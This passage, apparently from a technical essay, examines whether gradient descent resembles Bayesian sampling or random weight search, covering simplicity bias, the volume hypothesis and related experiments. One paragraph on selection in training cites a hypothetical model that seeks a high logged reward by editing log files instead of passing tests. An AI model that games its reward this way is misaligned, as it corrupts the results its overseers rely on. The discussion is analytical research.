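The proof uses the list of random networks again. A network that computes the right function passes every test, and the search draws one after about 1/p tries on average, so it will probably stop by then. In effect, the search chooses from about 1/p candidates, and the list exists before anyone looks at the training data. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε passes N tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any bad candidate passes is therefore below about (1/p)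 × e^(−εN), which is tiny when N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The extra term in the formula allows for a search that takes longer than average.

More data makes the guarantee much stronger. With twice as many examples, fewer than 1 in 10^52 of the networks that fit the training data would have an error rate of 10% or more, except for a similarly tiny fraction of training sets.

If p shrinks as the network grows, the number of weights could still matter, but Buzaglo and colleagues show that this effect can be small. They consider networks in which each weight takes one of Q equally likely values, including zero. A network with 100 inputs and one layer of 1,000 hidden units has 101,000 weights, ignoring biases. If Q is 16, specifying them all takes 404,000 bits.

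Now suppose a "teacher" network with only five hidden units produces the labels. The wide network computes the same function if five of its units copy the teacher's and all the others have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything, so only 1,500 weights are fixed. The surprisal is therefore at most 6,000 bits, and about 42,000 examples are enough. Doubling the wide network's hidden units doubles its weights but raises the limit on the surprisal only to 10,000 bits. If no small teacher can produce the labels, this argument gives no useful guarantee.

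### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* applies the same logarithm to anything that pursues a goal. It defines optimisation power as the surprisal of doing at least as well by random selection, so someone who achieves the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has exerted log2(8/2) = 2 bits of optimisation power.

One could rank a neural network's weight settings by training loss. The optimisation power of training is then the surprisal of drawing, at random, a network whose loss is at least as low as the trained network's. If one instead ranks the settings by number of training errors, and the trained network makes none, the optimisation power equals Bernstein and Yue's information content.

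A 2023 forum post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, tries to improve the definition. It replaces the random selection with a default distribution, which describes what one would expect to happen if nobody acted. It defines the power of an action with uncertain results as the average over its possible outcomes. It also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out.

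That last step proved difficult. One version measures the share of the expected benefit, relative to the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. But adding a terrible outcome to the list, even one with zero probability, can make this measure arbitrarily low. Another version, which originated with the researcher John Wentworth, translates preferences into a probability distribution. Doubling all the utilities then doubles the number of bits, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed. Yudkowsky's ranking avoids both problems. For example, doubling a network's loss function doesn't change the order of the networks, so the number of bits stays the same.

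### The tail-area objection

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared optimisation power to p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if only chance is at work. Statisticians call this a tail area, because it includes more extreme results that didn't happen. The commenter argued that the relevant quantity is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the actual outcome without an optimiser to its probability with one.

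Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome of 10 bits. This outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though random selection does this well only once in 1,024 tries, because an optimiser would have done much better.

This is a good objection to the essay's claim that highly optimised events are strong evidence for an optimisation process. The commenter grants that the measure works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. For instance, if an optimiser is equally likely to reach any of 1,024 levels of one bit each, an outcome between 100 and 101 bits has probability 2^−10 with the optimiser and 2^−101 under random selection. The optimiser makes this outcome 2^91 times more likely, and every further bit doubles the ratio. Without an assumption of this kind, higher surprisal may not mean stronger evidence for an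 optimiser.

For trained networks, the best reply is that we already know an optimiser was at work and want to know how small a target it hit. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a similar distinction, comparing Yudkowsky's measure to length, which gives an object's size but doesn't define what an object is.

The coding argument also gives a positive reason to use the tail. A receiver who asks for a network with a loss of at most 0.1 will accept one with a loss of 0.05. The sender can therefore stop at the first network that is good enough, and the length of the index depends on the probability of the whole tail. But this reply means no longer treating the bits as evidence of what produced the network, which would still require comparing how probable the result is under different processes.

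### Whether a shorter message exists

Once two people have agreed on a starting distribution, they can specify the target region in log2(1/p) bits plus a small overhead. No code can do much better for most regions of the same probability. Suppose they divide the weight space into 1/p regions, each with probability p. There are too few short bit strings to give every region a short codeword, so in any code, fewer than one region in a million can have a codeword at least 21 bits shorter than log2(1/p).

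Havasi and colleagues give a related result for averages. If averaging Q over all possible data sets gives P, then no code can have an average length below the average divergence between Q and P. They describe this condition as a strong assumption. It means that, before anyone sees the data, trained networks have the same distribution as random ones.

Real training may carry less information than the improbability suggests. If realistic data sets lead to a small and recognisable set of regions in weight space, the sender and receiver can agree on a code that gives those regions short names. The sender could also send the training program and its data instead of the region's index, and for some networks that message would be much shorter.

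## The view that training works like Bayesian updating

The third step of the inference attributes log2(1/p) bits to training, although p describes blind guessing. That would be right if training differed from random weight search only in speed. A random search that runs until a network fits the data draws from the starting distribution restricted to the weights that fit, which Bayesians call the posterior. If gradient descent also drew from the posterior, the improbability would describe both methods.

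### Why restriction yields log(1/p)

Let P be the starting distribution and p the probability of the target region. Restricting P to the region removes everything outside it and scales up the rest so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Call the result Q. Then:

Q(w) = P(w)/p inside the region, and 0 outside

information gained = average over Q of log2(Q(w)/P(w)) = log2(1/p)

The information gained is the KL divergence between Q and P, which is also the net message length in bits-back coding. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use this identity in their error bound in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. To apply the bound to trained networks, they assume that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the weights that give zero training error.

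If training always reaches the region but lands in some parts of it more often than a fair draw would, the divergence is larger. In the toy network, the divergence is 8 bits for a method that picks each of the four passing settings equally often and 10 bits for one that always returns the same setting. log2(1/p) is therefore the minimum for any method that always succeeds, and only a fair draw achieves it. The 2 extra bits come from the training program's bias toward one setting, which may have nothing to do with the data.

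### The surprise of each label

The total can also be split up by training example. The probability that a random network fits all the labels is

p = p(y1) × p(y2 given y1) × p(y3 given y1 and y2) × ...

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log2(1/p) = log2(1/p(y1)) + log2(1/p(y2 given y1)) + ...

This is the chain rule. Each factor is the share of networks that get the next label right among those that got all the earlier ones right.

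Suppose these shares are 1/2, 3/4 and 9/10 for three examples. Out of 800 random networks, 400 fit the first label, 300 of those also fit the second, and 270 of those also fit the third. The labels have surprisals of 1, 0.42 and 0.15 bits, which add up to log2(800/270), or about 1.57 bits.

An example that the remaining networks already predict well therefore adds little. A thousand more labels, each predicted with a probability of 99%, would add only about 14.5 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for a thousand coin flips. The order of the examples affects how much each one adds, but not the total.

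The improbability therefore measures how well the surviving networks predicted each new label. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw this effect on training sets of 10,000 images, where p fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the correct labels with random ones. They estimated p with the same kind of infinite-width approximation that Bernstein and Yue used.

### Simplicity bias in random networks

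Later labels carry little information only if the surviving networks agree on inputs they have not been tested on, and the Bayesian calculation does not guarantee that they will. For example, a model whose input consists of seven yes-or-no values could be just a lookup table, with 128 binary weights that each store the answer to one possible input. Random weights make all 2^128 functions equally likely. Each label then halves the number of surviving tables, as with Denker and Wittner's architecture that can compute every function. Every label therefore carries exactly 1 bit, and none of them helps predict the answers to new inputs.

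Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave differently. They used a network with the same seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, drew its weights at random up to 10 billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. The network produced some functions many times, whereas a lookup table would almost certainly never repeat a function in that many draws. The frequencies fitted a rule in which the function ranked r by frequency has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appears about once in 89 draws. If the rule holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

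The common functions were all simple. Since no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings with repeated patterns. The probabilities obeyed an upper limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. Using a different measure of complexity, they found a similar relation in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

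### Simple functions can still be rare

The upper limit follows from the same kind of coding argument that limits the complexity of networks found by guess-and-check. As a commenter on the forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* explains, once we have described the network's architecture, we need about log2(1/P(f)) more bits to specify the part of the weight space that computes f, so

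K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + a constant

Turning this around gives the limit on P(f). A complex function must therefore have a high surprisal, but the limit allows a simple function to have a high surprisal too.

The lookup table shows this gap: the function that always outputs yes has a very short description, but its surprisal is 128 bits, like that of every other function. The table still obeys the limit, because no complex function is more probable than the limit allows. The commenter makes the same point about fitting polynomials, and adds that ordinary feed-forward networks handle some simple functions poorly, such as those that require a loop. Valle Pérez and colleagues also say that the theory shows what form a bias would take if there were one, but does not prove that one exists. The evidence that neural networks often compute simple functions comes from the sampling experiments.

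Another complication is that complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), each function with a complexity of 40 bits is about 1,000 times less likely than one with 20 bits, but the 40-bit functions together are about 1,000 times more likely than the 20-bit functions together.

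Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied this balance in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the scale of the starting weights. They used the same seven-input problem, but with ten-layer networks and a different activation function, tanh, for which larger starting weights weaken the simplicity bias. They drew 100 million networks at each of several weight scales. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still around 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that most random networks were complex.

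Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and picking one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The network with small starting weights made far fewer errors than the one with large weights when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was complex. Networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs also generalised worse when they started with larger weights.

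Surprisal is therefore a rough guide to complexity in networks with a strong simplicity bias, but a poor one in other models.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Simplicity bias describes random networks, so a further claim is needed to connect them to trained ones. The volume hypothesis is meant to provide that connection, and Scherlis and Belrose set out several versions of it.

The strong version is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Many loss functions are negative logarithms of probabilities, so if L is the loss summed over the training examples, the posterior density of a setting w is proportional to

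ρ(w) × e^(−L(w))

where ρ is the density of the starting distribution. If two solutions fit the data equally well, training can then favour one of them only because it takes up more of the weight space, as measured by the starting distribution. Any tendency to generalise must come from the architecture, the starting distribution and the loss, and the optimiser contributes nothing beyond finding a low loss.

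In the weaker basin version, the chance that training ends in a particular low-loss region is proportional to that region's probability under the starting distribution. Training may still be more likely to reach some settings within the region than others.

Suppose the toy network's four passing settings form two basins of two settings each. Training reaches each basin half the time but always picks the same setting within it. The information gained is then 9 bits instead of 8 when counted over exact settings, but still 8 bits when counted over basins. So if all the networks in a basin behave alike, the basin version is enough to justify log2(1/p) as the information gained about behaviour.

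But gradient descent doesn't have to match even the basin version. For example, a network might have a single weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with a loss that slopes down to a flat floor 0.1 wide from the left half and to a floor 0.001 wide from the right half. Gradient descent ends on each floor half the time, because half of the starting points lead there, but random draws that pass the test land on the left floor 99% of the time. The chance that gradient descent reaches a solution depends on the size of the region of starting points that lead to it, which may have little to do with the size of the solution itself.

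Scherlis and Belrose also offer a version that allows for some unfairness of this kind. For two low-loss regions A and B, they write

log(chance of A / chance of B) = log(volume ratio) + log(density ratio)

The volume ratio compares the regions' probabilities under the starting distribution. The density ratio measures how much training favours one region over the other after allowing for volume. The hypothesis is that the volume ratio is the larger of the two. If A is 10^10,000 times as big as B, training would have to favour B by an even larger factor for B to be the more likely result.

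This is possible because small preferences also multiply in high dimensions. In a network with 30 million weights, a preference of 0.1% per weight compounds to about 13,000 orders of magnitude. Huge differences in volume therefore don't settle the matter without measurements of which weights training tends to reach.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the hypothesis could also explain why adaptive optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than SGD. These methods partly resemble natural gradient descent, which measures its steps by how much the network's outputs change instead of how far the weights move. This would partly cancel the advantage of functions that fill more of the weight space.

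### Why sampling takes too long

Scherlis and Belrose state the strong version mainly as an aid to intuition, and think it is probably false for real networks. One reason is the time needed to sample from the posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics can do this in principle. It adds random noise to each gradient step, so the weights keep moving instead of settling at the bottom of a basin. Over a long enough run, the time they spend in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability.

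"Long enough" means long enough that the weights no longer depend on their starting point. If the good solutions lie in separate basins, the weights must climb out of one and reach another many times. Scherlis and Belrose call the time required unrealistic for deep networks, and an ordinary training run stops much earlier.

Ordinary SGD is also noisy, because it uses small batches. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which this noise leads to a "tempered" posterior, in which the loss counts for more or less than in the standard formula. The steps must be small, the batches much smaller than the training set, and the pattern of the noise must change slowly across weight space. But this result, too, describes where SGD eventually settles.

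People who want to sample from the posterior have had to work around the problem. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that there are no theoretical guarantees for sampling the whole posterior of a neural network, and argues for studying the neighbourhood of one solution instead. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes a method that uses ordinary optimisation to find several solutions, then starts a separate sampler from each. The solutions it explores therefore depend on what the optimiser found.

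*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a Bayesian account of how networks learn to copy earlier parts of their input. The account agrees with training by Adam, but partly because the experimenters filtered out runs that had stopped at poor solutions, which a true posterior sampler would eventually leave. So the theory describes successful runs but is less informative about how likely a run is to succeed.

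### A bowl that gradient descent squeezes

Even in a single basin, where there is nothing to climb out of, gradient descent does not produce the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose show this with a quadratic loss. Here is a version with two weights, x and y:

L = ½(4x² + y²)

The bowl is four times as curved in the x direction as in the y direction. Suppose that both weights start from bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the starting density by e^(−L) gives a posterior proportional to

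e^(−½(5x² + 2y²))

The posterior's standard deviations are 1/√5 (about 0.45) for x and 1/√2 (about 0.71) for y, so it is about 1.6 times as wide in the flat direction as in the steep one. More data of the same kind would multiply the loss by some number and shrink both widths, but their ratio would always stay below 2.

Under gradient descent with very small steps, x (the steep direction) shrinks in proportion to e^(−4t) and y (the flat direction) in proportion to e^(−t), where t is the training time. At t = 1, the standard deviations are about 0.018 and 0.37, a ratio of about 20. At t = 2, the ratio is about 400, and it keeps growing exponentially.

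Random noise of equal strength in all directions would fix this and eventually bring the ratio to 2, as in Langevin dynamics. But the noise in SGD is stronger in steeper directions. If its variance were exactly proportional to the curvature, the weights would end up equally spread in both directions, which also differs from the posterior.

Bayesian updating and gradient descent also differ in how much information they gain. Moving from the starting distribution to the posterior gains about 0.7 bits. Gradient descent gains 5.9 bits by t = 1 and 13 bits by t = 2, and the total grows without limit as the weights converge on a single point. These extra bits specify ever finer digits of two weights that are already close to zero, so they carry almost no information about the network's behaviour.

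The example refutes the strong version but not the basin version, because it has only one basin, which gradient descent always finds. Testing whether the choice between basins is roughly fair in real networks requires experiments that compare gradient descent with random draws.

### Does volume explain generalisation or restate it?

Even if such experiments showed a fair choice, some critics would still doubt that "generalising solutions fill most of the volume" explains why networks generalise. Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on later data, so the training set alone can't determine which solutions generalise. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which one can define from the network and its starting distribution, and treat the large volume of generalising solutions as a consequence.

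The post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes a similar complaint about singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that treats networks as Bayesian learners and studies the geometry of their solutions. It calls the theory's guarantee of good generalisation "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". The guarantee is relative to the learner's own prior, so it is of little use unless that prior suits the problems we face. The lookup table is an extreme case, because it learns nothing about new inputs even when one samples its posterior perfectly.

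The same post also contains a reply, which explains generalisation by two claims that don't mention generalisation and could each have been false. The first is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a neural network's weight space than complex ones. The second is that SGD behaves roughly like uniform sampling from the weights that fit the data. The experiment by Mingard and colleagues supports this reply, since weakening the simplicity bias made networks generalise worse on simple problems.

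The argument still depends on an assumption about the world. In the comments, one reader imagines training a network with four hidden units on data generated by a network with three. The larger network has a spare unit, so its weights can be arranged in many ways without changing the function. Solutions therefore take up more of the weight space when the data come from a smaller network. Another participant asks whether this just assumes that the network's bias matches the world. The first reader replies that it assumes only that small networks are a good match for the process that produced the data. The other participant answers that this is the same assumption, given that large networks favour functions that small ones can compute.

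I think the second participant is right that no argument about weight space can remove this assumption.

The information measure log2(1/p) doesn't depend on whether the network generalises. Random labels also have a definite surprisal, even though a network that fits them will not generalise. The circularity objection therefore applies to volume as an explanation of generalisation, but not to log2(1/p) as a measure of information.

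### What selection leaves out

Treating training as a draw from the networks that pass a test also ignores how training reaches such a network. AI safety researchers have debated this mostly in connection with reinforcement learning, in which a reward score takes the place of correct labels. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that we should view such training as selection rather than as offering the model an incentive. It gives the example of a way to get a dog that sits on command without ever giving any dog a biscuit.

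*Reward is not the optimization target* gives more importance to the individual updates. On its account, rewarding a model for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as those for recognising trash. The result of training therefore depends on what the model was already doing when it was rewarded. If two networks have equally good scores and equally large volumes, training may still be more likely to produce one of them, because small rewarded changes lead to it and not to the other. The single-weight example with two floors has the same structure.

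Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whatever order the examples come in. Order can matter in gradient training, because each early step changes the weights used to compute all later gradients. If changing the order systematically changes which solutions training finds, the strong version of this view is wrong about those cases.

Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that it is a claim about results, which can be accurate without describing the mechanism. Insurers predict the number of car accidents in a year without modelling each crash. Reasoning from selection can also take in some detail about how a model behaves. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts a model's motivations from which of them would cause training to keep the model. One example is a model motivated to get a high reward number in the log files. Selection favours this model if its best option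 is to pass the test cases, but not if it edits the logs without affecting the reward used in training.

This reply holds only to the extent that the predicted frequencies are accurate. When they are, log2(1/p) gives the information gained, regardless of how the updates produced the result. When training is strongly biased toward solutions that random draws rarely find, the Bayesian calculation describes different networks from the ones people train.

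## Experiments that compare gradient descent with random weight search

Experiments can test whether training has such a bias by training many networks with gradient descent, working out what random weight search would produce from the same training data, and comparing the two groups. If the groups differ systematically, training favors some solutions more than random search does. Equal average accuracy is only limited evidence against a bias, because equally accurate networks can compute different functions.

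Random weight search is the hard part of the comparison, because with more than a few dozen training examples researchers have to estimate what it would find.

### How often each function appears

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) counted how often training arrives at each function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped as soon as the network labelled all of them correctly. After a million runs from different starting weights, they treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 new images. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers.

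They drew a million Bayesian samples using the infinite-width approximation that Bernstein and Yue also used. The training runs and the Bayesian samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each group, and a function's frequencies in the two groups were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and the Bayesian ones 1.61%.

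Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks that sorted pictures of clothing, for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that the Bayesian probabilities determine the outcome of training to a first approximation, and that the optimiser has smaller effects. For example, when they trained on the digits with the optimiser Adam, the error rate rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Random weight search has no batch size, so this difference must come from the optimiser.

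Training matched Bayesian sampling much less closely when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The trained networks misclassified 13.4% of new images, compared with only 5.8% for the Bayesian ones. Functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples but just 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues think that volume predicts the result of training only when some functions have vastly more volume than others. Random labels make the volumes more even, so the optimiser can have more influence on which function training finds.

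Defining a function by 100 answers weakens the experiment. Mingard and colleagues noticed that networks made their mistakes on different images almost independently, and that some images were much harder than others. The difficulty of each image therefore predicts a function's frequency quite well, and much of the agreement between the groups may just reflect that the same digits were hard for both. Peleg and Hein also object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to the networks people use in practice.

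### Guess-and-check on up to 32 images

Running guess-and-check itself avoids the approximation. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran it on LeNet, a small image classifier. They redrew all its weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until it correctly labelled a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes. Their version of LeNet had more than 10,000 weights. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, a network of this size can fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. The networks found by guess-and-check did far better, with reported test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this.

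However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses. In a network with ReLU units, doubling the weights of a layer leaves every label unchanged but lowers the loss once the labels are correct. They therefore rescaled each layer to a standard size before computing the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared SGD with guess-and-check within each bin. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses.

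Suppose, as a made-up example, that networks in a low-loss bin classify 95% of new images correctly and those in a high-loss bin classify 80% correctly, whichever method found them. If guess-and-check finds a network in the low-loss bin 10% of the time and SGD does so 90% of the time, their average accuracies are 81.5% and 93.5%. The methods have the same accuracy within each bin, but the networks SGD finds are far from a random sample of all the networks that fit the data.

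Chiang and colleagues also used other gradient-free methods to train networks on larger training sets, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. These networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But such methods use the loss as feedback, and according to the slides, these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

### How the starting weights changed the result

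In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein attributed the close match between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. They used each method to find 2,000 LeNet networks that fit 16 images of 0s and 7s. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that sets the spread of each layer's weights according to the layer's size, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy stayed about the same, because changing the scale of a layer doesn't change the labels the network predicts.

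Large starting weights hinder SGD because they produce large outputs. Once the network labels the training images correctly, large outputs make the loss very low, so the gradients almost vanish and training practically stops. This leaves the network with a small margin, so a slight change to an image could change the label the network gives it. With smaller starting weights, the loss is still substantial when the network first labels the images correctly, and SGD goes on to widen the margin.

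Peleg and Hein ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had already found. These networks made no training errors, yet SGD improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. Gradient descent therefore continues past typical points in the target region to a part that random draws seldom hit.

This could also help explain why Mingard and colleagues found closer agreement. In their main experiment, the Bayesian samples had to give outputs close to +1 or −1 on the training images, while guess-and-check accepts any output with the right sign. The stricter test excludes networks that only just get a training image right.

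Therefore log2(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights fit the data, underestimates the information that training carries. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the networks that fit the images generalises as well as a typical SGD network. Then SGD has gained about 10 bits more than log2(1/p). Those bits can't come from the training labels alone, since guess-and-check fits the same labels.

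### Wider and deeper networks

The two teams also disagree about width. Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks from guess-and-check generalise better. Peleg and Hein found the same when they used the same loss bins, but the opposite when they rescaled the loss differently. Chiang and colleagues had divided the outputs by the overall size of the weights, which is not comparable between narrow and wide networks. Peleg and Hein divided by how steeply the output changes with the image, which is more closely related to the margin.

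Peleg and Hein compared the average accuracy of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with that of networks found by guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training images. They tested three kinds of network, using up to 32 training images of digits or 24 photographs from CIFAR-10. As the networks got wider, SGD generalised better, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed. The probability that a random network fits the training images, and therefore the surprisal of fitting them, also hardly changed.

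Adding layers, by contrast, made guess-and-check less accurate and either reduced SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. It also made random networks less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the accuracy trend to the architecture because it was similar for both methods. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they note that deep networks often do well with more data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about width and depth in a simpler setting. The task is to recover an unknown matrix, or table of numbers, from several weighted sums of its entries. The matrix has low rank, which means that every row is a combination of the same few rows. In a rank-one matrix, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row. The learner represents its answer as a product of weight matrices, which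 act like the layers of a network.

Their experiments used 5 × 5 matrices and 15 sums. The sums fix 15 of the 25 unknown quantities, so a learner can get the other ten right only if it favours low-rank answers. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check loses any such preference as the layers become very wide, and its chance of a good answer approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the sums. This happens because each entry of the product adds up contributions from many hidden units, so in the limit the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting the 15 sums then gives no information about the other ten quantities, just as the labels in the lookup table never help with new inputs.

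The guess-and-check theorem holds for activation functions with f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh. The proof that gradient descent succeeds comes from earlier work by others and covers only two-layer networks with no activation function. It also requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink at least as fast as the width to the power −13.5, up to a constant factor. In the guess-and-check theorem, the variance doesn't shrink nearly that fast, so the two results do not compare the methods from the same starting distribution.

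Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check improves with depth, and that its chance of failure falls at least as fast as one over the number of layers. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so random weights in a deep network tend to give the right kind of answer. The proof assumes that the target has rank one, that the layers have no activation function, that the starting distribution keeps the overall product at a fixed size, and that the sums roughly preserve the sizes of low-rank matrices. With a target of higher rank, the same tendency could be a disadvantage.

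In the experiments, guess-and-check got worse as networks became wider and better as they became deeper, as the theorems predict. This also held for an activation function that the theorems don't cover. But the theorems contain unknown constants, so they don't determine how wide or deep a network must be. The result on width also assumes that the acceptable training loss is fixed in advance. Alexander and colleagues note that guess-and-check might generalise at any given width if the acceptable loss were much lower.

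### Volume and the size of the training set

Fan and colleagues tested, without random search, whether gradient descent finds solutions that occupy larger regions than other solutions to the same problem. The classifiers they trained on 60,000 digits also solve the problem of classifying just 60 of them, but training on those 60 alone never finds these classifiers. They occupy smaller volumes, which is consistent with the volume hypothesis, and the same pattern held on three other image collections.

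The volumes also shrank in a regular way as the training set grew. The longest radius R that they found in 500 random directions followed a power law in the number of training examples D:

R ∝ D^α

For a simple digit classifier, α was about −0.18, and the law held as D grew a thousandfold. Over that range, the radius shrinks by a factor of about 3.6. Volume scales with the radius raised to the power of the number of weights, so this would add about 1.8 bits of surprisal per weight if the starting distribution is roughly even across the region. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, α was −0.34, which would add about 3.4 bits per weight for the same increase in D. The method underestimates volumes, so these figures are more useful for comparing tasks than as absolute amounts.

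The pattern did not hold for modular arithmetic or a task with spiral-shaped data. With enough examples, training on these tasks produced solutions with smaller volumes than some of the alternatives. These small solutions may still be numerous enough to have more total volume than the others, but measuring one solution at a time can't confirm this. Fan and colleagues also found that volumes on these tasks varied about as much between random seeds as between amounts of data.

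Even where the pattern holds, it doesn't show that training reaches regions with probability proportional to their volume. Training could favour large regions more or less strongly than that. Fan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a version of gradient descent that favours flat regions. On the same data, it found solutions with larger volumes and better test accuracy than their usual optimiser did, so the choice of optimiser affects the volume of the solution found.

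### Where most of the solutions lie

One can find out how a typical random solution performs by estimating how much of the weight space lies at each level of test accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, with methods that physicists use to simulate molecules. They calculated an entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. One task involved language, but there they studied only a small network added to a language encoder whose weights stayed fixed.

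At low training loss, the settings with the highest entropy generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found. The version published in 2026, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, adds that the advantage was larger in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues point out that in one case it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

These results support the volume hypothesis as an explanation of generalisation, because most low-loss networks generalise well without SGD. But they count against the idea that training is a fair draw from the low-loss networks, since a fair draw would have done better than SGD. A follow-up by the same group, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found a bigger advantage for fair draws over SGD on tasks where networks memorise their examples long before they generalise. It compares gradient descent to cooling a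 material so fast that it gets stuck in a poor arrangement.

Peleg and Hein found that typical solutions are worse than those of SGD, but Yang and colleagues found that they are often better. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the first result came from training sets of at most 32 examples and the second from much larger ones, so they tested sizes in between.

### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all −1 or +1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. g(A, Q) is the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. When A equals the size of the training set, the Q that maximizes g is the test score of a typical solution. Guess-and-check would almost always find a solution with a test score near that value.

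A random walk among the settings would spend practically all its time on networks that fail. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, corrects for this by making common results harder to enter. It starts with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q), then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new scores, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
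3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which makes that pair less attractive in future.

At first f is about 2.72, so the estimates change quickly. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the program replaces f with its square root and starts counting visits again. It stops when f is very close to 1. The walk can visit all the pairs equally often only if the estimates have the right proportions.

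In the toy network, 4 settings pass the test and 1,020 fail, so an ordinary random walk spends 255 times as long among the failures. With the correct values of g, the algorithm always accepts a move from failure to success but accepts the reverse move only once in 255 tries, so it spends half its time in each group. The ratio of the two values of g shows how rare success is.

For the real networks, Pakman and colleagues divided the range of test scores into overlapping sections and ran a separate walk in each. Neighbouring walks sometimes exchanged networks, and the researchers used the overlaps to join the results into one curve. The longest runs took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per walk. Each step tested a network on all the training images and 10,000 test images.

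To limit the computation, they covered only networks with at most five training errors and test scores within a range of ten percentage points. The resulting relative counts show which test score is most common among the solutions but not what fraction of all networks are solutions, so they don't give p or its surprisal.

### Results with 30, 300 and 600 examples

The base network had one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one had twice as many hidden units and 151,862 weights. All three sorted either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing into ten classes. For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with SGD and with full gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. Both used a method that adapts gradient training to binary weights.

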